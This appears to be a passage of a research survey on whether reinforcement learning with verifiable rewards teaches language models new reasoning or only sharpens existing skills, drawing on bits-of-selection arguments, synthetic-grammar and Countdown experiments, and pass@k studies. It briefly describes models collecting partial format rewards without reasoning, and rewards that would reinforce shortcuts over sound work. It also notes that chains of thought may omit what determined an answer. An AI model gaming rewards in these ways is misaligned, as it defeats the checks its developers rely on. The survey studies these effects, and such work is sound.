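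An invented example ties this together by measuring "bits of selection", the number of times the odds of success have to double. Suppose that typing random tokens would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. The two contributions are

log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

On this measure, imitation accounted for about 97% of the change. The bits in this example measure how far training changed the model's chance of completing one task, whereas those in the table measure how much information the rewards give the model.

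Reinforcement learning would get a larger number on some tasks. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. Raising the success rate for each step to 95% raises the rate for the whole task to about 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Proponents reply that random typing would also do far worse on such a long task, so imitation still contributes more. They are probably right, but the measure depends heavily on its starting point. If the answer were twice as long, random typing might succeed with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the measure would attribute another 332 bits to imitation, much of it for spelling and grammar.

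Proponents of this argument accept that reinforcement learning matters, because a system that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that works 0.1% of the time, and they expect companies to use more of it. They leave open whether models could master a subject far from anything people have thought about, as long as its answers could be checked, but say nobody has demonstrated this yet. Their claim is about where existing models' abilities came from, and it leads them to expect the best performance where human examples and automatic checks are both plentiful, as in debugging software.

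### Few bits, but relevant ones

A reply published two days later accepted the count of bits but disputed what it implies. It argued that pretraining gives a model a lot of information, but most of it concerns things like the wording of old forum comments, whereas a reward shows whether the model did the task. If only one pretraining bit in a thousand helps with a given task, the real difference in efficiency is a thousand times smaller than the raw count suggests.

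Morris and colleagues had already made this point more formally. With k attempts at a question, the rewards carry at most k bits, and everything else in the attempts is noise for the task. But the rewards show which features matter. Suppose half of a model's attempts are correct. It checks its work in 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, and it begins with "Okay" in 60% of both. A method like GRPO would reinforce checking, while its updates for and against "Okay" would cancel out on average. A person's worked solution would show the model both habits without indicating which one matters, so the model would use capacity to copy both.

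This explains how reinforcement learning can bring large gains within a few hundred steps even though it receives so little information. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) compared it with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own attempts and a stronger model gives feedback on every token. When the weight changes from the two methods were scaled to the same size, distillation produced substantially larger reasoning gains, so part of what reinforcement learning does to the weights has little to do with the task. But distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task better.

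The reply also conceded that a few well-aimed bits of information are enough only if the model is already close to doing the task, and that they could never teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model imitates examples similar to the tasks it will face in reinforcement learning. This raises its pass rate enough for rewards to be informative and reduces how much reinforcement learning has to change.

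The change that training makes can look small when measured token by token. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of small open models, each a base model and its trained version, on mathematics problems. The two models in a pair preferred different next tokens at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five.

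In their main causal test, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This result is less informative than it sounds, because both models always chose their most likely token, so copying every disagreement produces practically the same text the trained model would write. Two other tests do show that the particular choices matter. Random replacements did not help, and substituting the trained model's choice only where the base model was uncertain recovered much of the gain.

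A trained model that differs from its base model on only a few tokens may still produce solutions that the base model would almost never write. In a 1,000-token solution, changing 1% of the tokens means ten different choices. If the base model would have made each of those choices 20% of the time, it would make all ten together about once in ten million attempts. The base model might still reach the same answer by another route, so this does not prove that the trained model can solve anything new.

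### Legible reasoning as evidence

Chains of thought could stay readable even if reinforcement learning had changed a model a good deal, so their readability alone doesn't show that it has done little. A transformer passes the results of its earlier steps forward mainly through the text it writes, and it starts out with a good command of human language, which may be an efficient medium for reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, and many training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point.

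Critics also say that familiar words can describe unfamiliar methods. A mathematician may reach an idea through vague images and half-formed associations, then write it up in standard terms. Most of the proof may be known material, with one small new step that makes the rest fit together. So even if a reader can follow every sentence of a model's reasoning, the model may still have learned a new way of choosing between approaches. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined the answer.

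Proponents accept that a readable chain of thought can contain something new, but not a whole new field. A teenager beginning number theory could not understand the notes she will write after twenty years of research, even the parts in ordinary words. Specialists, by contrast, can usually follow a model's chain of thought using concepts they already have. This is a reasonable argument against a complete transformation, but it has little bearing on smaller discoveries. The evidence would also disappear if developers started training models to reason without writing text.

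### Why laboratories pay for so little information

Outsiders guess that laboratories use around 20% or more of their training computation for reinforcement learning, which seems odd if models learn so little from it. But a company that spends its budget sensibly moves money between methods until the last dollar spent on each brings roughly the same benefit. Spending this much therefore suggests that an extra hour of reinforcement learning is worth about as much as an extra hour of pretraining.

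This spending does not contradict the count of bits, because companies are comparing what the next hour of computation would add, and pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. On one common estimate, ten times as much pretraining computation removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable prediction error. Rewards may also save human effort, since writing a test for an answer is often easier than writing a full solution. So the spending shows that companies find the few bits valuable, but it can't show how far those bits take a model from its base.

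Proponents of the imitation argument add that companies would prefer to get the same improvement by imitation, because it would cost far less. Companies do this whenever they can train on the answers of a model that already has the ability. But imitation cannot produce the first model with that ability. This is a substantial concession, because it means that reinforcement learning gives frontier models something they could not have copied.

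Synthetic data also makes it hard to separate what a model learned from rewards from what it learned by imitation. Suppose a model learns from rewards for months and then writes a billion tokens of correct solutions, which the next model learns to predict. Counted per token, the second model learned almost entirely by imitation, and it may have received billions of bits that way. Yet the solutions exist because a verifier selected them. Proponents themselves say that training on another model's reinforced reasoning should count as reinforcement learning. By that rule, imitation's share will fall as synthetic data spreads, even if most training is still next-token prediction.

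### What AlphaZero learned from

AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and surpassed the skill humans had built up over centuries, which suggests that reinforcement learning can sometimes supply a lot of information. Only a small part of that information came from the win or loss at the end of each game, because at every turn they also learned to match the move probabilities that their search produced.

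A Go board has 361 points, and a player may also pass. Naming one of these 362 options takes about 8.5 bits, so the search's choices over a 200-move game could supply up to 1,700 bits, while the game's result supplies at most one. The network already predicted many of those choices, so it learned less than 1,700 bits per game, but probably still hundreds. In effect, it learned to imitate a stronger version of itself that used more computation on each move.

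The limit on bits therefore comes from the pass-or-fail reward, and learning without human examples can avoid it. A language model could in principle get similarly dense feedback from its own search, but DeepSeek's attempt at something similar failed, as described above. On-policy distillation provides feedback on every token, but usually from a separate, stronger teacher. Until someone finds a reliable substitute for AlphaZero's search, AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that a language model can learn a comparable amount of new knowledge from rewards for final answers.

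### Which barrier the argument supports

Counting bits supports the sampling limit as a practical limit. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Raising that to near certainty takes about 20 bits of selection. A million attempts supply about 21 bits of reward information on average, which is just enough in principle. But at 100,000 tokens per attempt, they would use 100 billion tokens on a single problem. By contrast, a problem that the model solves half the time needs only one bit of selection, and each attempt supplies about one bit.

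The compute needed to find a rare solution directly grows in proportion to its rarity, while the information needed to make it common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. This explains why developers work up to hard problems through easier ones, which the argument does not rule out.

If the best people succeed at a task 50% of the time, ten bits of selection can take a model from 0.1% to well above them, so the shortage of information is not evidence of a performance ceiling. Ord thinks reinforcement learning is good at passing the human range in a narrow task, but he expects the shortage of information to limit breadth. Pretraining on broad data brought abilities that nobody had planned, whereas reinforcement learning may mainly improve the skills that developers choose to train. In DeepMind's early work on Atari games, training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.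 Language models may transfer skills better, since the models that Zhao and colleagues trained only on code puzzles also improved substantially at mathematics.

Whether right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model new concepts remains an open question. A new definition can be short, and a few bits might be enough to pick out a useful one if the model already proposes it occasionally. Rewards alone would be a very slow way to build a whole new field. People built modern number theory over about two centuries, with each generation learning in detail what the last had written. Models could also write out their verified discoveries for their successors to study, and those successors would then learn from the text as well as from rewards.

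## Experiments with models whose training data is fully known

When a commercial model solves a problem that looks new, outsiders can't rule out that its pretraining data contained a similar solution. Companies rarely publish this data, and there is too much of it to read through. Some researchers therefore generate their own data, using a made-up grammar or a set of invented people, for example. They train a model on a chosen part of the data and test it on the part they withheld. A program can often check every step of the model's solutions as well as the final answer.

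Full control over the training data requires pretraining a model from scratch. Two of the studies below did this, with very small models. The others started from openly available models and controlled only the data used in later training. Their results are easier to relate to ordinary language models but harder to interpret, because the models already had skills that nobody has catalogued.

### One task from start to finish

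Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rewriting rules. Each rule lets a letter expand into a particular string, and lets that string contract back into the letter. In one of their example grammars, "a" can expand to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". The word "ndiq" therefore contracts to "a" in three steps:

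ndiq → qiq → qs → a

They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on long chains of single steps like these. The chains switched randomly between expanding and contracting, so the model learned legal moves but had no examples of working towards a goal. They also excluded all shortcuts, so no line of the pretraining data applied two rules at once.

Next they expanded a single letter several times and showed the model the resulting word. The model's goal was to write a chain of rewrites that led back to the original letter. It earned a reward of 1 if the chain had the right format and ended with that letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether each step followed the rules, so the model could also earn it by breaking them.

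An answer could use at most 256 tokens, and this limit determined the difficulty. A solution written one step at a time fits at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2 and two steps too long at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are harder still, and training used only levels 1 to 3. Above level 1, the model has to take shortcuts, and two kinds are legitimate. A macro contraction merges consecutive steps, for example by rewriting "nds" directly as "a". A parallel contraction carries out independent steps together, for example by turning "ndiq" into "qs" in one line.

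Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, with 16 problems at each of five levels. It solved 10 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although none of its training problems came from those levels.

A program could classify every step, so the researchers could see how the model did this. At first it mainly became more reliable at single contractions. Macro contractions started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single ones. Parallel contractions became common later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers were shortcuts it had already used at earlier checkpoints.

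The supervised control was rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce its own successful attempts, much like the STaR method described earlier. The control model made as many attempts per problem as the reinforcement-learning model. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. It too produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

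Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose n attempts out of a group of G succeed, and some habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO, the group-based algorithm also used for DeepSeek-R1, strengthens the habit if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive and weakens it if it is negative. An invalid shortcut that appears in half of the successes and three-quarters of the failures scores −0.25, so it becomes rarer. Rejection fine-tuning throws the failures away, so the model copies the invalid shortcut along with everything else in the successful attempts. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps to explain why the control did so well early on.

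Both methods trained the model on its own attempts, so this comparison provides little evidence about imitating people. But it shows that training only on correct answers can be much less effective than also learning from the wrong ones.

The token limit may explain some of the base model's zeros at levels 4 and 5, because it cut off any solution made of single steps. The trained model learned to find much shorter solutions, which is an important skill, but the experiment does not show that the base model could not have solved these problems with more tokens.

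### New combinations in other tasks

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, which here is A × B × C + D. The researchers withheld the pattern A/B + C and 14 related four-number patterns, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, an openly available model, on the remaining patterns.

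They gave the original and trained models 1,024 attempts at every test puzzle. Each pattern had ten puzzles, so it could appear correctly at most 10,240 times. The table gives the counts for five of the withheld patterns.

| Withheld pattern | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
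| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The original model used 12 of the 15 withheld patterns correctly at least once, so most of them were rare rather than absent. These successes may have been luck, though, because its puzzle scores were not far from random guessing. Training mainly improved its ability to recognise when a pattern fits. Park and colleagues decline to say whether training created this ability or brought back something from pretraining, and they have no way to find out with a model like Qwen.

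After training on three- and four-number puzzles, the model also solved 68% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, compared with 2% before. A control model trained to imitate correct answers reached 33%, but it was a weak control because those answers included no reasoning. A second control trained on answers with reasoning did worse, but its reasoning consisted of randomly chosen wrong attempts followed by the right one. The researchers did not test either control on the withheld patterns.

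Park and colleagues argue that earlier work confused solving longer puzzles, which can require only more steps of a familiar kind, with solving puzzles whose pattern was withheld from training, which requires a new arrangement of steps. One of their examples is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by Yuan and colleagues (2025), which reported that reinforcement learning let a model handle unseen function compositions that its base model could not. If every test applies one function after another, a deeper composition is also a longer one. Abdulsalam and colleagues add that Yuan's group started from a large pretrained model, which may already have been able to compose functions.

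Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, removed combinations of operations from the training altogether. They invented four systems of symbols with their own arithmetic. In one, a model adds two three-letter codes letter by letter, using each letter's position in the alphabet, so ACZ and BBC make BDB. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five.

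The original models had failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the chains in that 22.6%. The proposed explanation is the effect described earlier, in which gains in reliability at each step multiply along a chain. In the paper's example, raising the accuracy of each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate over five steps from about 0.24% to about 17%. Accuracy on whole chains also followed the product of the step accuracies fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

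Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but their own example shows how much that depends on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% per attempt would solve the problem about 27% of the time with 128 attempts and about 92% of the time with 1,024. Many of the "impossible" chains may have just needed more attempts. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen mostly avoided this.

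### The parts have to come first

In all of these experiments, the model could already do the individual steps at least some of the time. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much earlier exposure a model needs. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Their program could change the story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, without changing the arithmetic. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

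In one experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in a second. Half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the second setting, at every length. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills there. At 1%, it improved even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model had enough practice problems in every case, so it presumably failed because it succeeded too rarely in an unfamiliar setting to earn useful rewards.

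Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with invented biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. In one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model must remember the partner from its training. It needs two component skills, reading a fact from the prompt and recalling one from memory, and must switch between them partway through.

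The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. One, trained directly on combined questions, answered 90% correctly when it had practised the same chain of relations with other people. It scored 76% when familiar relations came in a new sequence, but only 18% when the chain included a relation missing from its training questions. (This last figure is about 8% in a table in the paper's appendix.) The other version, trained on the two skills separately, scored only 35% on the familiar chains, but 24% on those with an unpractised relation.

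Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the version that had learned both skills. Versions that had learned only one skill gained much less. So did versions that had started with a few combined questions, even though their accuracy beforehand was about the same. More supervised fine-tuning on the same questions gave the best results on familiar chains, but reinforcement learning was more than twice as accurate on unfamiliar ones.

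Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the model's errors involved facts in the prompt, and the first mistake came on average less than a fifth of the way through the chain. Afterwards, 70% were failures of memory, and the first mistake came almost three-quarters of the way through. The model had become much better at combining facts from the prompt with facts from memory, so its main weakness was now the facts it had failed to memorise.

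These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models handled chains after practising only single steps, but the tasks differ. In Wang's tasks, a longer chain repeats the same kind of operation, so a model that can reliably do one step only has to do more of them. Cheng's questions require the model to switch between memory and the prompt, which neither component exercise includes. The two groups also taught the components differently, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised examples, and neither tested how much that mattered.

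A second apparent conflict is over whether a model should imitate solutions to combined problems before reinforcement learning starts. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning then added almost nothing, while Zhang and colleagues found that the imitation helped. Zhang's team kept total computation fixed and divided it between imitating solutions with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on problems of the same length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. However, Zhang's models had already mastered each operation in pretraining, and the worked solutions extended what they knew. Cheng's model went straight to combined questions and apparently memorised particular chains. Both findings are compatible with teaching the parts first, then showing some combinations, then using reinforcement learning.

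Knowing each part may still not be enough. In the rewriting experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two models that had seen contractions about equally often in pretraining. One had seen them in longer runs, the other more scattered among expansions. Under reinforcement learning, the second model developed far fewer valid shortcuts and behaved much like models that had seen few contractions. The habit of continuing to simplify a word was apparently the useful component, and the second model had not acquired it by learning the legal moves.

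### How hard the training problems should be

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning. Their base model had trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning at every difficulty they tried raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve.

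On longer problems, the choice of training problems made a large difference. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the base model occasionally succeeded, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, with gains both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded, did not produce comparable gains. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails on its first attempt but can solve within several, and updating the selection as the model improves. They think the choice of problems also explains much of the disagreement in the field, because studies that found no new abilities mostly tested familiar mathematics and programming, where pretraining had left little room for improvement.

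Training on a mix of easy and hard problems can also work. In the rewriting experiment, 60% of the training problems were at level 1 and the rest were too long to solve by single steps. The easier problems provided rewards from the beginning, and shortcuts learned on one problem could help with another.

The Countdown study seems to show the opposite. All three runs failed when Park and colleagues trained only on three-number puzzles, and all three failed when they removed a particularly difficult group of patterns. Three runs on four-number puzzles alone succeeded. The likely reason is the reward, which gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0.9 more for a correct one. Small models often stopped reasoning and earned only the 0.1, and harder, more varied puzzles helped them out of this. The result is therefore evidence of the risk of partial rewards as well as of the effect of difficulty.

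Park and colleagues also found that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to start dividing A before it has written the expression in parentheses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression, 77% when the three-number expression came first, and 88% when both sides had two numbers. When another model wrote the operator before both of its inputs, the difference between the first two forms mostly disappeared. Some combinations may therefore be hard to learn because of the order in which a model has to write them, even if it has learned every part.

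### From small worlds to frontier models

Nobody can list a frontier model's component skills, so we can't predict which problems lie just beyond them. The numbers from these experiments are also unlikely to carry over to frontier models. In Zhang's experiment, 1% of the pretraining data was about 100 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion, and large models evidently learn many specialised subjects from far less text than that. The need for some exposure before reinforcement learning is more likely to carry over than the 1% threshold.

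Reasoning in these worlds is also unusually easy to check. Zhang and colleagues could reward a model for each correct step, which raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4–5% compared with rewarding only the answer. Few real tasks come with a list of correct steps. A model can also easily work out which of a few dozen rules might be relevant, whereas choosing the right tools from all of mathematics may be most of the difficulty of a problem. However, a large model has many more skills to combine. With 100 skills there are ten billion possible sequences of five, so even a model limited to recombining them could do a great deal that no person has done.

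### Whether recombination is new

For whole solutions, the rewriting experiment is good evidence against the sampling limit. The base model failed every level-4 and level-5 problem in 1,024 attempts, and training included no problems from those levels, so training cannot have worked by amplifying rare successes on them. The model learned shortcuts on easier problems and used them on harder ones. The evidence comes from only 32 problems in one small grammar, with a tight limit on length, but the sampling limit, if correct, should have held in this kind of test.

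Cheng's results support the same conclusion, but less decisively. A model that had learned the two skills separately remained well behind the same model after reinforcement learning, even with 512 attempts per question. When the starting model had also trained on questions that combined them, it caught up within 32 attempts. But a model that fails 512 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.6%, and the starting model had unknown skills from Qwen's pretraining.

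The limit holds much better for the parts themselves. Zhang's models learned almost nothing in a setting they had barely seen, which fits the earlier argument that practice on easier problems can't make up for a step the model almost never gets right.

These results are weak evidence against the concept limit, because every macro contraction abbreviates rules that the researchers wrote down in advance. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to the standard lemmas that mathematicians reuse, and people probably do build some concepts by compressing familiar steps. In a follow-up experiment, they taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates, and then limited its answers to 128 tokens so that longer circuits required shortcuts. Reinforcement learning produced valid shortcuts. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4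 of the 40 circuits at each of four rising levels of difficulty, while the starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

The model had learned, for example, to delete a part of a circuit that always equals zero. It did this correctly with new variables in 20 out of 20 cases, and in 7 out of 9 cases it applied the same idea to a type of gate for which training had never required it. But it did not use a different kind of simplification, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with "X", in any of the 11 circuits where that would have helped.

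The design of these studies also makes a new concept hard to detect. In the rewriting task, the researchers classified each contraction as a single rule, a valid combination of rules or an error. They would have counted anything a model invented outside their grammar as an error.

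## Open models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Openly released language models allow a more realistic test than artificial grammars and invented biographies do. Anyone can download a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, give both the same problems and the same number of attempts, and see which problems each solves. If the training added new solutions, the trained model should solve problems that the base model keeps failing.

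### The curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

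Measuring pass@k from only k attempts per problem gives noisy results, so they used a standard estimator. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula given earlier would yield 67%, and on average that method comes out too low. The estimator is least reliable at the right-hand end of a curve, where k equals n. There, a single lucky success is enough to count a problem as solved.

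With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead, in one case by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. With more attempts, the base models' scores rose faster, and after tens or hundreds of attempts they overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The programming results followed the same pattern, which matters because a model can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

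The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

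| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the test problems more than doubled and pass@256 barely changed. After that, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points. On the test problems, accuracy rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. By the end, the model had made about 230 attempts at each training problem, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training for too long on too few problems.

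Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and the resulting model scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR only makes it better at finding the ones it has. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them. With each, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts.

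### Why this looked like proof

The sampling limit predicts all of these results. If training only raises the probability of solutions that the base model already writes, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model with one attempt, lose that lead as the number of attempts grows, and solve almost no problems that the base model can't. Yue and colleagues went further and argued that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models.

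Part of their case for this rests on perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text is for the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the trained version's answers had about the same perplexity as the more typical of its own answers, which suggested that it was likely to write such answers itself. But an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, for a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those tokens had a probability of 1% instead, the perplexity would rise only to 1.16, but the model would be more than 10^19 times less likely to write the whole solution. The measurement also covered only two problems.

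The benchmarks left little room for a different result. With 256 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, so at most 4% remained for a trained model to solve for the first time. AIME leaves more room for improvement but has only 30 problems a year.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the word problems that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed the problems that were easiest to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models had solved most of these problems with sound reasoning, which makes lucky guesses a less serious problem for the study, although the AIME check is tiny.

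The study is therefore good evidence that some widely used training runs mostly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. It can't show that every run must have the same effect, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the outcome. When they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

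### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-pass@k, which uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right.

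They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the gap was small, since the base model soon produced sound solutions there too. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, probably because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

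There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge them. They ran it several times on each chain of reasoning, compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge may still favour one model's style. They define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so a terse solution that skips a step can fail even if the model found the answer legitimately. Base models tend to write shorter solutions than models trained with reinforcement learning, and the judge is a distilled reasoning model, which may be biased towards long, explicit chains.

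These results are hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. The two groups read answers from different models, and neither hand-checked many AIME problems. The CoT-pass@k results weaken the claim that base models overtake trained ones, at least on hard and recent problems, but they don't show that the trained model reasons in ways the base model never does.

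Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding answers improves reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning with probability β, and a share p of the attempts is sound. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With large groups of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is

(α − μ)/σ for sound reasoning, and (β − μ)/σ for unsound reasoning

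where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 90%, β = 10% and p = 20%, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though no one checks it. The result depends on α being larger than β. If a shortcut reaches the right answers more often than careful work does, training will reinforce the shortcut. The proof also covers only the training problems, and it assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it doesn't contradict the sampling limit.

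When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Accuracy also rose on the harder training problems, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. This doesn't show that the model went beyond the sampling limit, because 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%, which is easily high enough for training to reinforce the occasional correct answer.

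### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported success on some tasks that its base model had failed in every attempt. As Wen and colleagues note, it also reported losses in pass@k. The head-to-head counts in *The Invisible Leash*, described earlier, show many more losses than gains for a later version of ProRL. Longer training may well have produced some new solutions, but the resulting model could not solve everything its base could.

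Findings also conflict for AceReason-Nemotron. Its developers reported significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. *The Invisible Leash* found slightly more losses than gains for the same model. Benchmark choice probably explains part of the difference, because a base model can guess a whole-number answer much more easily than a working program.

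Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains at high k in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They target the problems that GRPO can't learn from because every attempt fails. They repeated their three-step method three times for each of five models.

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
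2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model barely solves or just fails to solve, and the model learns to reproduce them.
3. GRPO trains the model on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

The new models' average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was 9.8 points higher than the starting models'. Ordinary RLVR lowered the starting models' average by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

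The models did solve more problems within 256 attempts, but the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Before each round of reinforcement learning, the model imitated a stronger teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation raises the whole curve. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions, compared with hundreds of thousands in DeepSeek's distillation, so the result suggests that a small amount of well-targeted imitation can help a lot. But Cai and colleagues report no model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning added.

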